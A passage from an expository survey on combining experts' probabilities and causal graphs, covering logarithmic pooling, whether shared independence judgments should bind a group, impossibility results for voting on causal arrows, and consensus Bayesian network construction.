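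External Bayesianity also helps in calculating the tables. Carla and Dev's group can find the pooled probability of a ring, given the coins, by pooling their two answers for each outcome of the toss, which gives 0.9 for two heads, 0.5 for a mixed pair and 0.1 for two tails. The group can't pool the two answers for the coins in the same way, because the coins' pooled probabilities depend on the disagreement about the bell. Pennock and Wellman's algorithm therefore starts with the last variable in the graph and works backwards, correcting each variable's table for the variables that depend on it.

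Some externally Bayesian rules that respect unanimity are not logarithmic pools, although Pennock and Wellman state that all of them are. Dietrich and List point out that the weights can vary with the experts' opinions, as long as updating on shared evidence never changes them. Genest, McConway and Schervish described the full set of externally Bayesian rules in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. One can get the logarithmic pool alone by also requiring proportional dependence on states, as Koliander and colleagues do for continuous quantities. Dietrich and List found such additions technical, and wrote in 2014 that a fully compelling characterisation was still missing.

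Later work has not settled the matter. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) cites two characterisations of geometric pooling, by Molavi and colleagues in 2018 and by Dietrich in 2021, that again require updating and pooling to give the same result in either order. But it rejects this requirement when experts have different priors, and proposes a weaker one that the linear pool can meet. Someone might agree because of cases like Ana and Ben's, where a drought is some reason to trust Ben more. The linear pool raises his weight, whereas the logarithmic pool leaves it at one half.

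Pooling rules can also be chosen by how forecasts are scored. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) studies a family of pooling rules that includes both the arithmetic and the geometric average. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains that each scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts has a matching pool, which guarantees the largest possible gain over trusting an expert picked at random. For the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, the matching pool is the geometric one. Its score exceeds the experts' average score by −log K in every state. No other forecast can guarantee more, because any other forecast gives at least one state a lower probability.

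This also explains why the logarithmic pool makes the coins dependent. If the group kept each pair of coins at 0.25 and pooled only the opinions about the bell, it would score much better than the average expert when the coins differed and no better when they matched. The logarithmic pool evens out this gain by moving probability to the matching pairs. Doing so makes sense for someone who wants a guaranteed score on the coins and the bell together, but it is a poor reason for an agency to believe that drought and conflict are linked.

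### Vetoes and added variables

If any expert with a positive weight gives a state zero probability, the logarithmic pool does too. If every state has at least one such expert who rules it out, all the scores are zero and the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore restrict it to experts who give every state some probability. Even then, one extreme opinion can dominate. If one of two equally weighted experts gives an event a probability of one half and the other gives it one in a million, the logarithmic pool of that event and its negation gives the event about one in a thousand, while the linear pool gives it about one in four.

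A veto is useful when the expert has good evidence for it. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) show that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling agrees with full Bayesian updating on the others' opinions when people start with the same prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate the idea with two tosses of a coin. One person sees the first toss land heads and the other sees the second land tails. Each gives zero probability to the sequences she has ruled out, so the geometric pool puts all its probability on the correct sequence, heads followed by tails. The arithmetic average gives that sequence a probability of only one third.

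Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that this result supports geometric pooling in particular. Harmonic averaging does equally well, and so does a rule that uses only the states the other person has ruled out. And someone who reports her probability for every sequence has usually revealed her evidence, so it would be easier to ask her what she saw.

When the experts' evidence makes hypotheses more or less likely without ruling any out, geometric pooling uses only part of it. In another of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, two people who share a prior about a coin's bias each watch a separate set of 100 tosses. One sees 70 heads and the other sees 30. Pooling their opinions about the bias geometrically gives the same result as updating the prior on 50 heads in 100 tosses. That is the right proportion of heads but only half the data, since together they saw 100 heads in 200 tosses. If both had watched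 the same 100 tosses, pooling would use all the evidence, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists repeated evidence among the cases in which geometric pooling is exact.

The dependence on the choice of variables is a bigger problem for causal models. If Carla and Dev leave the bell out of their model, the logarithmic pool gives two heads a probability of 0.25. If they include it, the probability is 0.3125, although neither has changed their mind about the coins. Similarly, an agency could make drought and conflict dependent in the pooled model by asking its experts to add a common effect they disagree about, such as food prices. It could avoid this by pooling opinions about the two causes first and opinions about their effects afterwards, but it would need the experts' graphs to know which variables are the causes.

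## Should an independence judgment that all experts share bind the group?

No acceptable pooling rule keeps every independence that the experts share, so a group has to decide how much losing one matters. Genest and Wagner would drop the requirement to preserve shared independencies, while Bradley and colleagues would keep part of it. The impossibility theorems can't settle this dispute because they show only that several conditions conflict, not which one to drop.

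### Independence by coincidence

Laddaga defended the requirement by arguing that people usually decide which events are independent for theoretical reasons, before they have any numbers. Ana and Ben fit this description, since each used independence to work out the probability that both events happen. A pool that loses the independence may therefore discard a judgment they were surer of than any of their probabilities.

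Lehrer and Wagner reply that many independencies don't arise this way. Suppose someone thinks four racehorses, a, b, c and d, have chances 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9 of winning. She then gives "a or b wins" probability 2/3 and "b or c wins" probability 1/3. Both statements are true only if b wins, which has probability 2/9, the product of 2/3 and 1/3. Her numbers therefore make the two statements independent, although she has probably never thought about it. Lehrer and Wagner doubt that anyone would want to protect this independence, even if every bettor's numbers happened to imply it. They think the same about competing scientific hypotheses.

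This is a good reply to a requirement that covers every pair of events, but drought and conflict are a different case. Lehrer and Wagner acknowledge in a note that a prior judgment of independence matters in some situations, such as repeated trials. Wagner found in 2011 that, under more reasonable restrictions on pooling, a group can keep any fixed, finite list of discrete variables independent. An agency could therefore ignore coincidences like the one in the horse race and list only variables such as drought and conflict, but it would still have to decide whether to keep those two independent.

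### Why a drought is evidence about the experts

If the agency has no idea whether Ana or Ben has the right probabilities, its probability of conflict starts at 0.55. News of a drought is then evidence for Ben, who considered one more likely, and the probability that he is right rises to

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.615.

The probability of conflict becomes 0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.6, or about 0.56.

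The agency has learned something about its experts without supposing that drought leads to conflict. It still treats the two events as independent given which expert is right. If it stayed at 0.55, it would be ignoring evidence about which expert to believe.

Elkin and Pettigrew describe a similar case. Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better track record, so it seems natural to give more weight to his opinion about whether she will win today.

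Repeated trials make the argument hard to reject. Suppose one expert says a bent coin lands heads 40% of the time, the other says 80%, and both regard the tosses as independent. A group that trusts them equally starts with a probability of 0.6 for heads. After ten heads in a row, it should be almost certain that the second expert is right and raise that probability to about 0.8. But a group that had to keep the tosses independent would stay at 0.6 no matter how many heads came up.

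The case of Ana and Ben needs an extra assumption, which is that whoever is right about drought is also right about conflict. The agency might reject this if it thinks that a talent for predicting the weather says little about a talent for predicting wars. Suppose it considers each expert equally likely to be right about conflict, whoever is right about drought. There are then four equally likely cases, and the probability of drought with conflict is

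(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.3575.

This equals 0.65 × 0.55, so drought and conflict stay independent. An agency that averages the experts' probabilities for each event and then multiplies the averages in effect makes this assumption.

### An argument from betting

Elkin and Pettigrew also present an argument, due to Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli, that the shared judgment should bind the group. If a group's pooling rule violates independence preservation, the group will find some set of bets acceptable even though the set is certain to lose it money. The averaged probabilities can't produce such a loss by themselves, because they obey the probability axioms. The group must also be committed to something that conflicts with them, such as the independence judgment that averaging failed to preserve.

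For example, Ana and Ben's group might make three bets:

- It pays 36.5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if drought and conflict both happen. This is the average of their probabilities for both.
- It sells, for 35.75 cents, a ticket worth 55 cents if there is a drought. This is 0.65 × 55 cents.
- It agrees that, if there is a drought, it will sell for 55 cents a ticket worth a dollar if there is conflict. The price is 55 cents because everyone agrees that a drought doesn't change the probability of conflict.

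If there is no drought, the group loses 0.75 cents on the first two bets, and the third never takes place. If there is a drought, the group receives 55 cents for the third ticket and pays out 55 cents on the second. If there is also conflict, it pays a dollar on the third ticket and collects a dollar on the first. It therefore loses 0.75 cents in a drought too, with or without conflict.

The group could avoid the loss either by keeping the independence judgment and paying only 35.75 cents for the first ticket, or by giving up the judgment and charging about 56 cents for the third. The example is therefore an argument for consistency and gives no reason to prefer either solution.

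### Observing a drought and preventing one

Laddaga's worry is more serious when the agency wants to change something. Suppose that it could prevent a drought by seeding clouds. Neither Ana nor Ben thinks that drought affects conflict, so the probability of conflict would stay at 0.5 in Ana's model and 0.6 in Ben's. The agency would also learn nothing about which of them is right, because its own action would have determined whether there was a drought. The weights would therefore stay equal, and the pooled probability of conflict would stay at 0.55.

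| | Probability that Ben is right | Probability of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| The agency observes a drought | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| The agency observes good rains | 0.286 | 0.529 |
| The agency causes or prevents a drought | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The average of the two distributions is therefore misleading only if someone interprets its correlation as causal. For Ana and Ben the resulting mistake would be small, but for the earlier experts, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the averaged probability of conflict is 0.68 given a drought and 0.32 given good rains. An official who thought drought caused conflict would expect cloud seeding to cut the risk of conflict by more than half, even though both experts say it would have no effect.

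The agency can avoid this mistake by calculating the intervention's effect in each expert's model and then averaging the results, with weights that reflect what it has already observed. If it has seen a drought begin and then ends it, the probability of conflict stays at about 0.56, because the drought is still evidence for Ben's model.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Experts may also share an independence judgment but disagree about what causes what. Bradley and colleagues describe three ways of reaching the same conditional independence, illustrated here with food prices. Elena thinks that conflict raises food prices and that high prices make people migrate. Farid thinks that arriving migrants raise food prices and that high prices lead to conflict. Grace thinks that conflict, prices and migration are unrelated. All three accept that conflict and migration are independent given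 food prices, but Elena expects a price cap to reduce migration, Farid expects it to reduce conflict, and Grace expects it to do neither.

If any one of the experts is entirely right, the independence holds. But each of them might be only partly right. Suppose that conflict raises food prices, as Elena thinks, that migration does too, as Farid thinks, and that high prices cause neither. Food prices are then a collider, so conflict and migration are dependent given prices. All three experts would have agreed on a false independence judgment, even though Elena and Farid were each right about one cause of high prices.

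Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, discusses a similar problem with preferences. The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin objects that people may share a preference for incompatible reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his example, the people of a poor, traditional country all want a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life disappears, which they welcome. The other expects only a little extra traffic and wants the old way of life to survive.

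Suppose each group thinks its preferred outcome is 80% likely and values that outcome at 1, the other outcome at −1, and having no bridge at 0. Each group then values the bridge at 0.6. An observer who averages the groups' probabilities and values will consider the two outcomes equally likely and value each at 0. She therefore values the bridge no more than having no bridge, although everyone in the country wants the bridge.

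Mongin argues, without relying on averaging, that an observer needs reasons for her ranking, that people's preferences are not themselves reasons, and that the reasons behind these preferences conflict. She might still support the bridge, but only by siding with one group's reasons.

Bradley and colleagues treat independence in much the same way. They hold that the group should not overrule a unanimous independence judgment that rests on a unanimous causal judgment. This does not cover an independence like the one that Elena, Farid and Grace accept, which has no such causal basis. A rule that uses only probabilities can't distinguish the two kinds, so it would have to preserve both in order to preserve the causally grounded ones.

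### When the experts have different evidence

Mongin considers a similar fix for the Pareto principle, under which unanimous preferences bind the group only if its members also agree on the underlying rankings of probabilities and values. He rejects it because even a unanimous probability judgment can be wrong given everyone's combined evidence.

He imagines an urn in which most balls are black and a few, say one in ten, are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd, where zero counts as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can infer that each drew a white ball. She should therefore be certain that the total is even, although both people think an even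 total is unlikely.

Shared independence judgments can fail for the same reason. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins. One expert sees only the third coin, and another learns only whether the total number of heads is even. Each rightly considers the first two coins independent. But anyone with both pieces of evidence knows whether the first two coins match, so she can infer one from the other. The number of heads is a common effect of all three coins, and combining the evidence makes the first two dependent. The experts also agree that no coin affects another, and that causal judgment is still correct, because turning over the first coin would not change the second.

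In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people tell each other their answers. Each can then work out that the other drew a white ball, and both change their minds. Mongin conjectures that harder cases would need many more rounds of exchange. Bradley and colleagues note that linear and geometric pooling assume that the experts will not revise their opinions further before the decision. Without some such assumption, it is unclear why the group's probabilities should preserve even an independence judgment that has a causal basis.

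### Which agreements the group should keep

Wagner observes in a 2014 lecture that the conditions worth imposing on a pooling rule depend on what the pooled distribution is for. It might be a compromise that lets a committee finish its work, or the beliefs of an outside decision maker who has heard the experts. A committee that publishes a model of famine for others to plan with has good reason to keep drought and conflict independent, because readers may take any correlation as a claim about the world. But a decision maker who is unsure whether to believe Ana or Ben has good reason to accept the correlation. Ana would be in the same position if she came to think Ben was as likely to be right as she was. She would then consider a drought relevant to her estimate of conflict, so the experts would no longer all share the independence judgment.

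If the group trusts the experts' shared judgment that neither event affects the other, it should use that judgment to predict the effects of interventions, whatever the pooled distribution is for. It should also treat the events as independent in its probabilities if the experts have already shared their evidence and if an expert's being right about one event is no sign of being right about the other. If the experts agree for different causal reasons, the group needs to believe that one expert's causal model is entirely right in order to rely on their agreement.

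The two independence judgments that the famine experts share don't depend on that assumption. They hold whichever of the experts' arrows are correct, because none of the three experts draws an arrow into rainfall, into conflict, or directly from rainfall to famine.

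## Can a group vote on causal arrows one at a time?

The obvious procedure for a group, a majority vote on each possible arrow, doesn't always produce a causal graph. In the famine case it gave the agency Expert 3's graph, but in another example from Bradley and colleagues the result isn't a causal graph.

Three new experts, here called Hana, Igor and Julia, agree that rainfall (R) affects crop yield (Y). Hana thinks that poor crops lead to famine (F) and that famine leads to conflict (C). Igor thinks that famine leads to conflict and that conflict ruins crops. Julia thinks that conflict ruins crops and that poor crops lead to famine.

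| Arrow | Hana | Igor | Julia | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R → Y | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Y → F | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| F → C | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| C → Y | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Each expert's graph is acyclic, but the winning arrows form a cycle from crop yield to famine to conflict and back to crop yield. The agency can't build a Bayesian network on a graph with a cycle, and the votes don't show which arrow to remove. Keeping every arrow that at least one expert draws produces the same cycle. Keeping just the unanimous arrows avoids it but leaves only R → Y. Famine would then have no connection to crop yield or conflict, which none of the three experts believes.

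### Four conditions that no rule can meet

Bradley and colleagues ask whether some other voting rule would do better, and set four conditions for it:

- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of acyclic graphs.
- Acyclicity: the answer never contains a circle.
- Unbiasedness, which has two parts. Independence means that the group's verdict on an arrow depends only on which experts draw that arrow. Neutrality means that the rule favours neither "yes" nor "no", so if every expert changed her mind about an arrow, the group would change its verdict too.
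- Non-dictatorship, in the same sense as for pooling rules.

They prove that no rule meets all four conditions if there are three or more variables. The independence condition, like event-wise independence, concerns the rule, not the variables.

The theorem comes from judgment aggregation, the study of how groups vote on logically connected claims. "Crop yield affects famine", "famine affects conflict" and "conflict affects crop yield" are connected because acyclicity allows any two of them to be true together, but not all three. In *Aggregating Causal Judgements* (2006), an early version of the paper, Bradley, Dietrich and List derived the result from a more general theorem by Dietrich and List.

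A short argument shows why the conditions conflict. A set of experts is decisive if the group accepts an arrow whenever exactly those experts draw it. The conditions imply that the same sets are decisive for every arrow. By neutrality, whenever the experts split into two camps, exactly one camp is decisive. Any three decisive sets must share a member. Otherwise each set could draw a different arrow of a three-arrow circle, and the group would accept the circle although no expert had drawn all of it.

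Take any two decisive sets. The experts outside their overlap can't form a decisive set, because that set and the original two would have no member in common. The overlap must therefore be decisive. Suppose that Hana belongs to a decisive set with other members. Either Hana alone is decisive, or the set of everyone except Hana is. If the set of everyone except Hana is decisive, its overlap with the original set is also decisive, so Hana can be removed from the original set. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single decisive expert, who is a dictator.

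The result resembles Arrow's theorem about elections. If three voters rank the candidates x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. Arrow showed that with three or more candidates, only a dictatorship can respect unanimous preferences, compare candidates pair by pair, and always return a consistent ranking. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) treat rankings as one kind of graph and extend Arrow's result to many other kinds.

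Causal graphs leave a group more freedom than rankings do. A ranking must put x above z if it puts x above y and y above z, so accepting some comparisons forces the group to accept others. Acyclicity only forbids arrows, so a group can always avoid a cycle by leaving arrows out. The unanimity rule does this without a dictator, and it fails the four conditions only because it favours "no" over "yes".

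Every way around the theorem gives up at least one of its conditions. Bradley and colleagues think the best choice depends on the decision, the kind of disagreement and how far the group trusts its experts. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), which uses their two-stage approach, also concludes that the theorem leaves no single rule for combining the graphs.

### Experts who agree on a time order or line up

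If the experts agree on the order in which things happen, and draw arrows only from earlier to later, the combined graph can't contain a circle. The agency can then use any threshold, even a single vote. The first three famine experts could all accept the order rainfall, conflict, crop yield, famine, but no order fits all three graphs drawn by Hana, Igor and Julia. Bradley and colleagues think agreement about time order is plausible in at least some situations.

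Using separate variables for each year may help to remove the circle. Hana may be thinking of fighting that follows a famine, and Julia of fighting that comes before a harvest. A poor harvest this year could then lead to famine, the famine to conflict next year, and the conflict to another poor harvest, so all three experts could be right. However, they would have to judge about twice as many variables. The agency could instead accept the circle, but Bradley and colleagues regard this as a major departure from the usual view of causation.

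Majority voting also avoids circles if the experts can be ordered from left to right so that, for every arrow, those who draw it are all on one side of those who don't. With an odd number of experts, the majority's graph is then the middle expert's graph. This is because the supporters of any arrow form a block starting at one end of the line, and the block is a majority exactly when it includes the middle expert. With an even number, the majority's graph consists of the arrows that both middle experts draw.

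The first three famine experts line up with Expert 3 in the middle. She and Expert 1 draw C → F, she and Expert 2 draw C → Y, and all three draw the other two arrows, which is why the vote returned her graph. Hana, Igor and Julia can't line up, because whoever stood in the middle would reject an arrow that the other two accept.

The pattern has to hold for every possible arrow, and there are twelve of these with just four variables. It might hold if the experts differ mainly in one respect, such as how much they blame politics rather than the weather. But an agency can't assume this before it has seen their graphs.

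### Asking for more than a majority

An agency that gives up neutrality can require more than a simple majority for each arrow. Bradley and colleagues show that this is certain to prevent circles if and only if the threshold is above (m − 1)/m of the experts, where m is the number of variables. With four variables and five experts, an arrow needs more than 3.75 votes, so at least four experts must support it.

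To see why four votes are enough, suppose that four arrows formed a circle and each had votes from at least four of the five experts. At most one expert left out each arrow, so at most four experts left out any of them. At least one expert must then have drawn the whole circle, which is impossible because each expert's graph is acyclic. The same argument rules out shorter circles. In general, if each arrow in a circle of m arrows has votes from at least k of n experts, at most m(n − k) experts left out an arrow. If m(n − k) < n, or equivalently k > (m − 1)n/m, at least one expert drew the whole circle, which is impossible.

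Requiring three votes out of five would not be enough to prevent a circle. Two experts could leave out only Y → F, two others only F → C, and the last only C → Y. Each arrow in the circle would then have at least three votes, although no expert had drawn all three arrows.

Once there are at least as many variables as experts, the threshold requires unanimity, so any expert can veto any arrow. Other rules have a similar problem. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss (2017) study graphs whose arrows show which arguments in a debate attack which others. They prove that if there are at least as many arguments as people, any rule that always preserves acyclicity, decides each arrow separately and treats all arrows alike must give someone a veto. They call treating all arrows alike "neutrality", which is different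 from treating "yes" and "no" alike.

A group could give one trusted expert a veto and let a majority decide which of her arrows to keep. The result can't contain a circle, because her graph doesn't. If Hana had the veto, the group would keep Y → F and F → C but drop C → Y. Chen and Endriss consider such rules better than letting a few people decide everything, but still unfair to the others.

More seriously, high thresholds leave too few arrows. For the first three famine experts, the threshold again requires unanimity, so the agency would keep only R → Y → F and leave conflict unconnected. Its model would then treat conflict and famine as independent, even though all three experts think conflict causes famine and disagree only about how.

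According to Bradley and colleagues, a high threshold prevents circles and keeps the model simple, but it can impose independencies that the experts never accepted. An unnecessary arrow usually does less harm than a missing one, because the probability tables can still give it no effect. This is a reason to doubt that a group should treat "yes" and "no" votes alike. However, it favours lower thresholds, while the danger of circles favours higher ones.

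The same bound appears in work on combining graphs that algorithms have learned from data. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights each graph by how well it predicts data the algorithm has not seen. It proves that a threshold of 1 − 1/p of the total weight guarantees an acyclic result for p variables. With more than twenty variables, that threshold is above 0.95, the highest value the paper suggests trying. Some modellers accept a lower threshold without the guarantee. For example, *Structural Causal Model with Expert Augmented Knowledge* (2020), on oxygen therapy in intensive care, kept the arrows that a simple majority of seven algorithms supported.

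### Settling the arrows in sequence

A group can keep majority voting if it gives up the independence condition instead. Under a sequential priority rule, it votes on the possible arrows in a fixed order and automatically rejects any that would complete a circle with those already accepted. *Causal Order* (2023) works through the case of three variables, where the decisions on the first two pairs restrict the last one only if they form a chain, such as Y → F → C, which rules out C → Y.

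For Hana, Igor and Julia, everything depends on which arrow of the circle comes last.

| Last arrow considered | Graph the group adopts, besides R → Y | Effect of guaranteeing a normal harvest |
|---|---|---|
| C → Y | Y → F → C (Hana's) | Less famine and less conflict |
| Y → F | F → C → Y (Igor's) | No effect on either |
| F → C | C → Y → F (Julia's) | Less famine, no effect on conflict |

Someone who wanted money for irrigation could therefore get Hana's graph by holding the vote on C → Y last, without changing anyone's vote. Bradley and colleagues warn that whoever sets the agenda may exploit the rule this way. They suggest choosing the order by some principle, such as which questions are more basic, but then the group has to agree on that principle.

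The votes can also set the order. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar when combining graphs from several algorithms. After deciding which variables to join, it adds colliders in order of support and rejects any that would close a circle. Ordering by votes leaves less room for manipulation, but it wouldn't help with Hana, Igor and Julia, because each of the three arrows in their circle has two votes.

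Other researchers let circles form and repair them afterwards. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with votes from three algorithms. In a network of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the pairs, leaving almost a hundred in dispute. *CauTion* settles these by weighted votes, sometimes with a language model's help. If a circle remains, it has the model reverse or delete the circle's less certain arrows. *MaSCoD* (2026) has language models judge X → Y and Y → X separately, so it must also deal with pairs that have arrows in both directions. The final graph in such methods depends partly on the repair procedure, much as a sequential rule's result depends on the agenda.

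### The nearest acyclic graph

A distance-based rule handles all the arrows at once, so nobody has to choose an order. The distance between two graphs is the number of arrows that appear in one but not the other, so a reversed arrow counts twice. The group adopts the acyclic graph with the smallest total distance from the experts' graphs. If the majority's graph has no cycles, the group adopts that graph because it is the nearest. Otherwise, the rule removes the cycles while overruling as few votes as possible.

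Suppose seven experts vote, of whom three share Hana's opinion, two share Igor's and two share Julia's. Then Y → F and F → C have five votes each, and C → Y has four. Dropping C → Y breaks the circle with the smallest total distance, 8, so the group adopts Hana's graph. Igor's and Julia's graphs are each at a distance of 10. The group drops C → Y although most of the experts drew it, because whether it keeps one arrow now depends on the votes for the others.

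If only Hana, Igor and Julia vote, their three graphs tie at a distance of 4, and the group needs another rule to choose between them. Endriss and Grandi note that distance-based rules are typically intractable to compute, whereas threshold rules are very easy to apply. For small models like the famine example, though, a computer can check every graph.

Endriss and Grandi describe an alternative that takes less computation, which is to adopt whichever expert's graph is closest to the majority's. This can't produce a circle, and it isn't a dictatorship, because the choice of expert depends on everyone's opinions. But the group may lose arrows that most of the others drew. Bradley and colleagues also allow that a group might sometimes let one trusted expert decide the graph, as long as it then pools everyone's probabilities.

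### When each expert names a different intermediate

Suppose three experts agree that V₁ affects V₂ but disagree about how. The first thinks the effect goes through V₃, the second through V₄ and the third through V₅. Each expert draws two arrows that nobody else draws, so every arrow gets one vote out of three. A majority vote rejects them all, as does a majority vote in sequence or any higher threshold. The group's model would then make V₁ and V₂ independent, which all three experts deny.

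The distance-based rule also fails here. The empty graph has a total distance of 6 from the experts' graphs, while each expert's own graph has a total distance of 8. Because distance is measured by counting arrows, it doesn't reflect that all three graphs contain a path from V₁ to V₂.

Bradley and colleagues, who credit the case to an anonymous referee, use it to show that a group may have good reason to give up the independence condition and look at more than the votes for each arrow. They offer no solution. If the experts agree on a time order, the group could keep every arrow with at least one vote. This would include all three paths, but in a larger model it would also include every arrow that any single expert believes in.

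The group could instead ask each expert whether V₁ affects V₂, directly or indirectly. All three would say yes, so the group could draw a single arrow from V₁ to V₂ and leave out the disputed intermediates. The group could not use this model to predict the effect of intervening on V₃, but the experts disagree about that effect anyway. Asking the first three famine experts the same question would restore the link between conflict and famine, which is lost when each arrow needs a unanimous vote.

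Unanimous answers to such questions can't form a circle, because each expert would have to accept the whole circle herself. Majority answers still can, as they do for Hana, Igor and Julia, whether the question is about direct or indirect effects. Two of the three think that crop yield affects famine, two that famine affects conflict, and two that conflict affects crop yield. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) avoids voting and merges only models that meet certain compatibility conditions, so the merged model keeps their indirect effects and contains no circle.

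## How is one graph built that claims only the independencies all experts accept?

A group can treat each expert's graph as a list of independence claims, rather than voting on arrows, and look for a graph that claims only the independencies every expert accepts. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables always qualifies because it claims no independencies, but it needs as many numbers as the full joint distribution. The group therefore wants the simplest graph that qualifies, which *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures* (Peña, 2011) defines as the one whose probability tables need the fewest numbers. Earlier researchers had wanted the graph that keeps the most shared independencies, and Peña left open whether the two definitions always agree.

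The simplest consensus graph can still be more complicated than any expert's. Kofi thinks that A and B both cause C, while Lena thinks that C causes both A and B. Kofi therefore considers A and B independent until he learns C, whereas Lena considers them dependent until she learns C. Because they share no independence judgment, the consensus graph needs all three possible arrows, including one between A and B that neither expert drew. If the variables are all yes-or-no, it needs seven numbers to specify its probabilities, compared with six for Kofi's graph and five for Lena's.

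### Rewriting the graphs to fit one ordering

Matzkevich and Abramson (1992), in *The Topological Fusion of Bayes Nets*, proposed a way to build such a graph. In Peña's version, it has three steps:

1. Choose an ordering of the variables.
2. Rewrite each expert's graph so that every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one, adding arrows where necessary so that the new graph claims nothing the expert denies.
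3. Keep every arrow that appears in at least one of the rewritten graphs.

Because the experts' graphs all follow the same ordering of variables, combining their arrows cannot create a cycle. Experts claim independence by leaving arrows out, so a graph that keeps every expert's arrows implies only independencies that everyone accepts. Peña proves that, for the chosen ordering, no other graph that implies only shared independencies needs fewer numbers to specify its probabilities.

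The second step works by reversing arrows. To reverse an arrow from A to B, the group also adds an arrow to B from each of A's parents, and an arrow to A from each of B's other parents. For example, if rainfall and conflict both affect crop yield and the group reverses the arrow from conflict to yield, the table for conflict must now give the probability of conflict for each level of yield. That probability also depends on rainfall because yield is a collider, so the group must add an arrow from rainfall to conflict.

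The method can combine the graphs of Hana, Igor and Julia, whose majority vote produced a circle. This example uses the ordering rainfall (R), conflict (C), crop yield (Y), famine (F).

| Expert | Original arrows | Rewritten arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Hana | R → Y, Y → F, F → C | R → C, R → Y, C → Y, C → F, Y → F |
| Igor | R → Y, F → C, C → Y | R → Y, C → F, C → Y |
| Julia | R → Y, C → Y, Y → F | unchanged |

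Together, the rewritten graphs contain five of the six possible arrows, all but the one from rainfall to famine. The consensus graph therefore encodes the only independence that all three experts accept, which is that rainfall and famine are independent given conflict and yield. Specifying its probabilities takes eleven numbers, while the experts' own graphs take seven or eight. An ordering that fits Hana's or Igor's original graph would have produced all six arrows and lost this independence.

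No arrows need to be reversed if one ordering fits every expert's graph, as it does for the first three famine experts. Keeping all their arrows preserves both of the independence judgments they share. Peña reports that José del Sagrado and Serafín Moral studied this easier case in 2003 and also let the experts use different variables. They showed how to build one graph for the independencies that every expert accepts (the intersection) and another for those that at least one expert accepts (the union). The union allows sparser graphs, but it is a weak standard for a consensus because any expert's own graph meets it.

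### Why the best graph is hard to find

Four variables have only 24 orderings, so a computer can try them all, but ten variables have more than three million. In *Some Complexity Considerations in the Combination of Belief Networks* (1993), Matzkevich and Abramson show that several versions of the problem are NP-hard, so probably no method solves every case quickly. Even with two experts, it is NP-hard to find either the fewest reversals that let their graphs fit together or the reversals that add the fewest new arrows.

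Their proof starts from the problem of finding the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle in a graph, which is known to be hard. They show that reversing those arrows also breaks every cycle. They then cut each arrow into three pieces and give the middle piece to one expert and the outer pieces to the other. Neither expert's graph has a cycle, but the two combined contain all the cycles of the original graph. A quick way to make the two graphs fit together would therefore solve the original problem quickly.

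The number of arrows a reversal adds is only a rough guide to how many independencies it destroys. In one of their examples, a reversal that adds one arrow seems to destroy more independencies than another that adds two.

Peña proved that finding the consensus graph itself is NP-hard. His proof needs at least three graphs, and he left the case of two open. He also showed that a group can have several different consensus graphs. For instance, suppose that Malik draws A → B → C → D and Nora draws B → A → D → C. They share two independence judgments:

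- A and C are independent given B and D.
- B and D are independent given A and C.

No DAG can claim both the judgment about B and D and the judgment about A and C without also claiming an independence that Malik or Nora denies. Malik's ordering gives a graph that keeps only the judgment about B and D, and Nora's gives one that keeps only the judgment about A and C. Both graphs have five arrows and need eleven probabilities if the variables are yes-or-no, so neither is simpler. A consensus graph never claims an independence that an expert denies, but it may omit one that they all accept.

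Peña also found mistakes in the two procedures that Matzkevich and Abramson published for rewriting a graph to fit an ordering. Both procedures begin by repeatedly picking a variable with no children, but they don't specify which to pick if there are several. In Peña's five-variable example, a bad choice adds unnecessary arrows, so the rewritten graph loses an independence it could have kept, though it still implies none that the expert denies. Peña corrects this by picking the childless variable that comes last in the target ordering. He proves that the corrected procedures work and that their running time grows with the cube of the number of variables.

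Rewriting is therefore fast, but choosing the ordering is hard. Matzkevich and Abramson required an ordering that fits at least one expert's graph. Peña dropped this requirement, and in his preliminary experiments the best ordering almost never fitted any of the original graphs.

In 2021, José Puerta and colleagues published a faster way to choose an ordering. They tested it on sets of 10, 20 or 30 graphs with 10, 25 or 50 variables, according to *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis* (Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues, 2025). That paper describes the orderings as near-optimal, but Puerta and others who developed the 2021 method also worked on it.

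### What happens as experts are added

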